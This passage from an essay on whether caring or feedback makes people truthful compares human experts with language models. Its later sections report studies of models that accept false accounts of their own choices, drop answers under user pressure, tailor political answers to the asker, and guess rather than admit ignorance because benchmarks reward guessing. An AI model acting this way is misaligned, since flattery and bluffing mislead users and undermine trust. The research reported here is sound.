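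Debaters were assigned their sides at random, so we can be confident that the side a debater was given affected what she believed. We can't be as confident that having much to lose affected what Dean believed, because we can't compare him with a lawyer who had the same memories but less to lose. Nor can we be as confident about the people at risk of Huntington's. However, the experiment doesn't show exactly why having a side affected belief. Debaters wanted their side to win, but they had also just spent 15 minutes looking for arguments in its favour, and the researchers found that these arguments explained part of the effect.

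### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are the usual example of people who state probabilities for a living and get them right. The American National Weather Service has given the public a percentage chance of rain since 1965. In the 1970s, the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler compared thousands of these forecasts with the weather that followed. The forecasters were excellently calibrated, meaning that it rained about 30% of the time when they said 30%, and about 80% of the time when they said 80%.

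Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning will be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. But the forecasters gave high probabilities on some days and low ones on others, and stayed well calibrated throughout.

The forecasters had good reasons to care, since pilots and farmers relied on them. Doctors care about their patients too, but they do not always judge probabilities as well. In a 1981 study, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead asked doctors to estimate the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia. Of the patients the doctors considered nearly 90% likely to have it, only about a fifth did. The doctors probably cared no less than the forecasters. But missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so they may have preferred to overestimate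 the risk.

One difference is that a forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, while a doctor may never learn what happened to a patient who went home and didn't come back. The forecaster also makes the same kind of forecast hundreds of times a year, with the help of computer predictions, and can look up how often it rained when she gave a 30% chance of rain.

Even so, good feedback doesn't guarantee an honest forecast. Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) reports that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Unexpected rain annoys viewers more than carrying an umbrella they didn't need, so the broadcaster had a commercial reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Its forecasters could presumably have done better, since they could see whether it rained as easily as anyone else. In Williams's terms, they probably lacked Sincerity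 rather than Accuracy.

### Forecasting political events

Politics is much harder to predict than tomorrow's rain. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They were hardly better than chance at some tasks, and simple statistical rules beat them. The experts most in demand with the media were, if anything, less accurate. Many who were wrong said they had been nearly right, or that their prediction would still come true.

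Other people did much better in forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led a team that recruited thousands of volunteers, who gave probabilities for events such as a leader losing office before a certain date. They could revise these estimates as news came in. The organizers scored the volunteers by squared error, the same principle that Schwardmann and colleagues used to pay the debaters.

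In 2014, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues reported that they had randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course in reasoning about probability, and some to teams whose members could discuss and criticize one another's forecasts. Both the training and the teams made people more accurate. The researchers also put the top 2% of forecasters into teams together. These forecasters stayed well ahead the following year, when they should have fallen back towards the average if they had just been lucky.

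The volunteers received a gift voucher for taking part, worth the same whether or not their predictions were right. Many of Tetlock's earlier experts had careers and reputations in the subject they were predicting. So the people who seem to have had more at stake in politics were not more accurate. The comparison is rough, because the two groups answered different questions, and the volunteers could see their scores and may have wanted very much to do well. But that would have given them a stake in being accurate, whereas an expert with a famous theory has a stake in the theory being right.

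### When experience produces skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein disagreed for years about how far to trust experts. Klein had studied firefighting commanders, who often recognize a good plan at once without comparing it with others. Kahneman had spent his career documenting mistakes. When the two tried to settle their differences, they found they mostly agreed, as they report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

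Kahneman and Klein concluded that experts can develop trustworthy intuitions under two conditions. The situation must contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the expert must be able to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They think medicine and firefighting offer fairly reliable clues, but long-term political forecasts and predictions about individual shares offer practically none. The forecasting tournaments don't contradict this, because most of their questions had an answer within a year.

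An expert's confidence is not one of the conditions. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he got to know them and could tell how they would do in combat. The training school reported that the assessments were almost worthless as predictions, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

Kahneman and Klein also describe nurses in a unit for newborn babies who could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't tell researchers how they did it. The researchers then went through particular cases with them and found a set of signs, some of them not yet in the medical literature. The nurses' judgements about the babies were reliable before they could explain them, so a person who can't give her real reasons may still be worth listening to.

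### Whether feedback matters more than caring

These cases suggest that people are reliable mainly because they regularly find out when they are wrong. Most of the people in these cases care, but only some are reliable, and those tend to be the ones who get quick, clear feedback or correction from colleagues. Many professionals get neither. Collins mentions in *Expertise*, a set of teaching notes, that recruiters and admissions officers don't usually see how the people they chose turn out, and that judges don't get quick feedback on their parole decisions. A parole judge may care deeply about public safety and still have no way to learn which of her impressions are accurate.

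The feedback has to be about accuracy, however. Debaters find out within hours whether they have won, but the result reflects how persuasive they were. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters got higher marks when their beliefs happened to match the side they had to argue. If debaters learn anything about belief from winning, it may be to believe what they say. The more experienced debaters showed less than half as much bias about facts as the others, but just as much about their side's chances of winning in other debates.

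Statistical formulas can be accurate without caring about anything. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from a personality test. For each clinician, he worked out how much weight they gave to each of the test's 11 scales, and made a formula that applied those weights the same way every time. A clinician, by contrast, may give two different answers when shown the same case twice. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied.

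This shows that what the clinicians had and the formulas lacked, including concern for patients, didn't improve these diagnoses enough to make up for the clinicians' inconsistency. The clinicians might still have done worse if they had cared less, and the formulas could only combine 11 numbers.

The evidence for feedback has gaps too. Weather forecasters differ from doctors in many ways, so comparing the two professions can't isolate the effect of feedback. The tournament experiments are stronger because the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to training and teams. But all the volunteers could see their scores, so those experiments are better evidence about training and teamwork than about feedback. Feedback also didn't reduce Kahneman's confidence in his own impressions, perhaps because he received only overall results, which didn't show him where he had misjudged individual candidates.

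### Why people build checks and use them

Someone who believes that caring makes us truthful can accept that feedback accounts for most of people's reliability. On this view, caring makes people reliable by leading them to seek correction and accept it. People still have to keep the scores, read them and change what they do. Murphy spent much of his career working out how to judge forecasts, presumably because he wanted them to be good. In the tournaments, Mellers and colleagues found that the volunteers who updated their forecasts most often tended to be the most accurate, which suggests that taking trouble over the questions helped.

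In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes how he replaced an army interview for recruits that had turned out to be nearly useless. In the new version, interviewers asked factual questions about a recruit's past and scored a few traits separately instead of relying on an overall impression. The interviewers hated it, and one complained that Kahneman was turning them into robots, but the scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had.

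This supports the defender, since Kahneman changed the interview only because he cared that the old one didn't work. But the new interview made the interviewers more reliable, as the till does for the bored cashier, even though they cared no more than before and resented the change.

The answer also depends on what people care about. Families at risk of Huntington's could get a perfectly accurate test for a few hundred dollars, but most cared too much about the result to take it. Dean and his colleagues cared about the Watergate investigation and worked hard to keep investigators from finding anything out. A defender of the claim could plausibly say that these people didn't care about the truth itself, but we would then need some sign of caring about the truth other than a willingness to be corrected.

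A fairer test would vary feedback and caring separately. Researchers could ask people to forecast local events, some affecting their own jobs and some not, and show a random half of the forecasters their scores every week. If seeing scores helped about equally with both kinds of event, and people who saw no scores did no better on the events that affected their jobs, feedback would look more important than a personal stake. If people ignored their scores except when their jobs were involved, the defender would have a good reply.

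## AI systems given the same tests

Kahneman's army interviewers became more reliable without caring more about their work. AI systems allow a more extreme comparison, because many philosophers doubt that these systems care about anything. Researchers have begun giving them tests that psychologists designed for people, including the swapped-choice trick.

### Swapped choices for people and chatbots

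In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a choice blindness experiment on people and a similar one on fifteen LLMs. In both, the task was to read part of a conversation and pick the better of two possible AI replies. AI companies pay people to make such choices and use the results to train chatbots.

In the human experiment, 50 online workers each picked one reply from each of 20 pairs. For half of the pairs, they then had to explain their choice on a new page that was supposed to show only the reply they had picked. For four of these pairs, the page secretly showed the other reply. The workers pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps and let 91% pass, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

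One participant picked a reply explaining that people call Lucifer the morning star because of the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected reply, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet. The participant praised it as specific and accurate.

But such clear cases were a minority, as only 42 of the 200 explanations drew on the swapped reply. Another 69 fitted the reply the person had chosen, although a different one was on the screen, and 71 were too vague to match to either. Nine people who had never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some of those who stayed silent had probably noticed the swap. The workers also had little reason to care, since Wu paid them regardless of their answers. They agreed with the preferences already recorded for these pairs only 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

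In the machine experiment, each model judged 200 pairs of replies and explained its choices. Wu then responded as if the model had picked the other reply, with a remark such as "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked what made that reply stronger. Nine of the fifteen models accepted this false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 first called a reply unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear after Wu said the model had preferred it.

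Most of the models therefore seem much better than people at noticing a swap, but they had an easier task. An LLM produces each answer from the whole conversation so far, which still contained the model's choice and its reasons. The human participants had to remember a reply that was no longer on the screen. With a transcript of their choices, they would presumably have caught nearly every swap too.

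Wu made the task harder by having models state their choice without giving reasons. Four of the fifteen then accepted the false account significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six others still detected nearly every swap. Wu plausibly concludes that some models had only been comparing the new remark with their earlier explanation. But the letter of the chosen reply was still in the conversation, so when DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account, it still had a record of its choice, unlike a person who has forgotten a face.

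DeepSeek-R1 may have treated the remark as a request to argue for the other reply. Some of the people who defended swapped photographs seem to have understood their task the same way. A model that objects may not be using the record of its first choice either, because both replies are still in the conversation and it can judge them again. Deleting that record wouldn't make the test fair, since the model could then only judge the replies again, while a person usually remembers something.

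Wu also tested open pressure, in which the user correctly stated what the model had chosen, said that the other reply was much better, and told the model to reconsider. Among the thirteen models that took a sound version of this test, the median model gave up its choice 91.4% of the time. The models switched because the user disagreed, not because they accepted a false account of what they had chosen.

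Many models that corrected a false statement about their choice abandoned the choice itself a moment later. The user had given them no reason to, though changing one's mind can be reasonable when two replies are about equally good. People also yield to pressure, but Asch's subjects, who did so, faced a whole group. Wu didn't put the human raters under similar pressure, so we can't say whether they would have held out longer.

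*Aligning to Illusions* is a preprint by a single author, and other LLMs did most of the classifying of answers. The fifteen models tested included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but none of the newest, such as GPT-6 Astra. The fifteen also differed greatly from one another, so it is risky to generalize from them to all chatbots.

### How well models explain themselves

A speaker can know what it chose without knowing why. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how the model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

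The students who read about the drowned baby made a similar mistake. They gave a common theory about what moves readers, just as Claude gave a common account of how people add. But a child who says she carried the 1 may be reporting a step she consciously took, whereas Claude had not written down any steps it could report.

Other self-reports are more accurate. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) compared the reasons two OpenAI models gave for their choices with what influenced those choices. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat. They gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100, for features such as ceiling height and natural light. They then multiplied each option's features by these weights and added up the results, and the character chose the option with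 the higher total.

They then trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. Afterwards, the models' choices for Macbeth and the others followed the weights closely. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature. The models' answers correlated with the weights revealed by their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini.

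The models couldn't have inferred these answers from their earlier choices, which weren't in the conversation. They also couldn't have inferred them from what people usually like, because the weights were random, and the same models did hardly better than chance without the training.

The correlations rose to about 0.75 when the researchers also trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The training also improved reports about new characters whose preferences the researchers hadn't set, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the best result found for people is about 0.80. The professional stockbrokers scored 0.34. These comparisons are rough, because the tasks differed and people rarely get 50 examples of accurate self-description to learn from. But the models improved because they received correct examples,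 without having any more to lose.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. When the models learned to choose as Macbeth would, they may also have learned to describe his taste, without needing to examine how they choose. Similarly, a woman who has helped a friend look for a flat could learn both to pick one for him and to say what he likes, without observing herself picking.

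Even so, GPT-4o's reports were more informative than Claude's account of its addition. We should therefore ask which kinds of causes machines can report and under what conditions, as the experiments led us to ask about people.

### Standing by one's own answer

People often stick to a choice because it was theirs, perhaps to avoid regret or looking foolish. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar bias in several LLMs, though it is hard to see why a model would have either motive.

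Most of their results come from Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model. It chose which of two latitudes was right for a city, and then got a chance to change its answer. Before the second choice, the researchers sometimes told it what another LLM had answered and how accurate that LLM was. They left the model's first answer visible in some trials and replaced it with "xx" in others. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice.

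The model did not simply copy the answer it was shown. When the researchers replaced some of its correct answers on an easy task with even and odd numbers, it changed 74.5% of the wrong replacements. But when they said that the visible answer to a latitude question came from another LLM, seeing the answer made no significant difference. A careful reasoner would be influenced by another LLM's answer rather than its own, since only the other LLM's answer is new evidence.

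Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency, but the bias may not require one. People who state an opinion in writing usually go on to defend it, so a program that learned from their writing might do the same without any self-esteem to protect. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

The same model gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% confident in an answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other one. The model's confidence should fall to

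(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. When Gemma couldn't see its own answer, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have. In this example that would take it down to about 37%, and the model would switch.

People tend to make the opposite mistake, giving too much weight to whatever supports them. Gemma resembles people in favouring its own answers but not in how it treats advice, which is a good reason not to infer from one shared bias that a model and a person work alike.

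### Partisan answers without a party

The clearest human cases of motivated reasoning are political, so researchers have tried to reproduce them in LLMs. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four American studies with 8,558 participants in total. In one of the original studies, people who read about an energy law moved closer to their party's position if they expected to have to justify their loyalty to the party.

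None of the models followed the human pattern closely. We would expect this if a model has no party to be loyal to, but it isn't strong evidence of that. Only three of the ten models answered often enough for the researchers to use them in all four studies, and a model's average answers can differ from people's for many reasons.

People's opinions on a policy also matched their ratings of the arguments for and against it more closely than the models' opinions did. This consistency may not be to their credit, because a partisan who rates arguments by whether they support her party will also be very consistent.

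The results change when researchers tell a model to play someone with political views. Pate and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dash and others that reported that models with an assigned persona reason in a way that resembles human motivated reasoning. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models playing left-wing or right-wing social media users became more polarized about which messages they endorsed. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), two larger models became more likely to classify a message as hate speech when it attacked the side they were playing. A smaller model just flagged more messages of every kind when it played someone on the left.

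A persona can change a model's answers in ways that don't resemble the effect of a motive. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reports that ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on reasoning tests, on average, when researchers told it to answer as a physically disabled person instead of an able-bodied one. Disabled people have no motive to fail such tests, so the model was presumably applying a stereotype. Pate and colleagues also gave some models personas in one of their four studies, but still did not reproduce the human results.

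Models may pick up partisan habits from people who did have a stake. A program that predicted football results by averaging what fans write about their own teams would overrate every team without supporting any of them. If LLMs get their partisan answers in a similar way, these experiments show that people can pass bias on to a system with no evident wish of its own, not that such bias can arise where nobody wants anything. The experiments also support the objection that Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raised about human partisans, that a biased answer doesn't by itself reveal a motive.

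Models can also adjust their answers to the politics of the person asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) describes a test in which six models answered 500 questions from opinion surveys. When the asker gave no personal information, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions. This fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but hardly changed from 70–77% when the asker claimed to be an academic studying AI.

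These were questions of opinion, so the models weren't necessarily less accurate, but their answers depended on the user. Newer models still do this to some extent. According to *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), AI agents with a note in memory that the user was a Republican cited more right-leaning sources. On average, a right-leaning source replaced a left-leaning one in about one answer in five. The shift was statistically significant in only two of the six models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

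A junior analyst who knows her boss likes a merger may slant her report in the same way, but she may do it to keep her job. The most likely explanation for the models' behavior is that people rewarded agreeable answers during training.

### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains false answers without mentioning caring. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

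Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model can learn to spell words it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so it can only know the ones it has read. Even then, it may not have learned a date that appeared just once, perhaps in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, a model's error rate on such facts will be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

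The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many are missing. A birdwatcher who sees many species only once in a week can assume there are many more she hasn't seen.

The proof applies only to models that imitate their training text with sensible probabilities. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that used a list of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would make no such errors. Such a program would be reliable without caring, as a thermometer is, but useless for most of what people ask.

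Developers could train ordinary models to admit ignorance more often, but the standard tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests. One gave partial credit at best for "I don't know". The other nine gave no credit for it or for a wrong answer, so even a guess with one chance in 365 of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Students bluff in exams marked this way because they care about their marks.

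Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.) The average score for answering is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. At 75%, answering and abstaining are equally good. Bullock and colleagues used the same principle when they paid people for saying "don't know" about politics.

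Kalai and colleagues propose this rule but don't claim that existing models would follow it. The rule helps only if a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which give some evidence that this is possible. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reward-based training, and less so afterwards.

This happens because early training scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that followed, and a model gets the best average score when its probabilities match the real frequencies. The squared-error rule that Schwardmann and colleagues used to pay debaters also gives the highest reward, on average, for reporting the probabilities one actually believes.

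Gemma's confidence was informative too, though Kumaran and colleagues had to scale it down to match the model's accuracy. In about 88% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model was more confident in the right one. A model can therefore contain useful information about its own uncertainty and still guess if its training rewards guessing.

Models still differ a lot in how often they abstain from answering. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) measured how often ten small open models failed by answering instead of abstaining. At the study's starting setting, the rate ranged from about 13% for Qwen 9B to 43% for Gemma 4B. Larger models weren't always better, since Ministral 14B failed 38% of the time and Ministral 3B 25%. These figures are weak evidence about the most capable models and no evidence of how people would have done.

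A useful comparison would need to give people and current models the same new questions, the same penalty for wrong answers, and the same access to search. Kalai and colleagues note that search alone wouldn't discourage guessing, because under the usual scoring a model that finds nothing still loses no points by guessing. The researchers would need to count both the wrong answers each side gave and the questions it declined, since anyone can avoid mistakes by never answering.

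Kalai and colleagues suggest that people learn to admit uncertainty in "the school of hard knocks", where somebody who invents birthdays will soon embarrass himself. This is close to the claim that caring makes us truthful. But fear of embarrassment teaches caution only to people whose mistakes are discovered. The tour guide who made up a date for the bridge was also avoiding embarrassment, and his tourists went home before they could find out.

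### Whether a penalty is a stake

A penalty for wrong answers looks like a stake in accuracy because it depends on whether the answer is correct. A student who loses three points loses something she wants. Philosophers disagree about whether a model loses anything. If nothing is good or bad for an LLM, as Butlin and Viebahn argue, it loses nothing. But anyone who agrees with Cappelen and Dever that ChatGPT has desires could say that a system that reliably acts to avoid penalties wants to avoid them.

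The case for calling a penalty a stake is weakest when the penalty appears only in the instructions. A sentence about losing three points affects the model's answer, but usually nothing happens to the model afterwards. A penalty in training does have a lasting effect, because it changes the model's connection strengths and makes similar answers less likely. This still needn't involve anything like minding the penalty, just as frost can make a population of plants hardier by killing the tender ones without any plant disliking the cold.

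If a model trained with such penalties became as reliable as careful people, it would count against the claim that caring is necessary, unless the penalties are stakes. Someone could defend the claim by counting them as stakes, but would then have to accept that a machine can have something at stake, which Haugeland's followers deny.

Penalties also depend on somebody knowing which answers are wrong. Much of a chatbot's training relies on a reward model, a program that learns from human raters to score replies. Wu trained several reward models after reversing some of the raters' choices. Reversing 10% of the choices lowered a small model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a developer might not notice. Reversing half made the scores worthless. The highest-scoring of 64 replies was then no better than one picked at random, even though the top score kept rising as the number of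 replies increased.

The human experiment doesn't show that ordinary training data are this bad, because nobody reverses raters' choices in ordinary training, and a rater who misses a swap on a later page has already recorded her real preference. But if raters barely prefer one reply to the other, or like the more confident one without checking it, a model can become very good at earning their approval without becoming more accurate.
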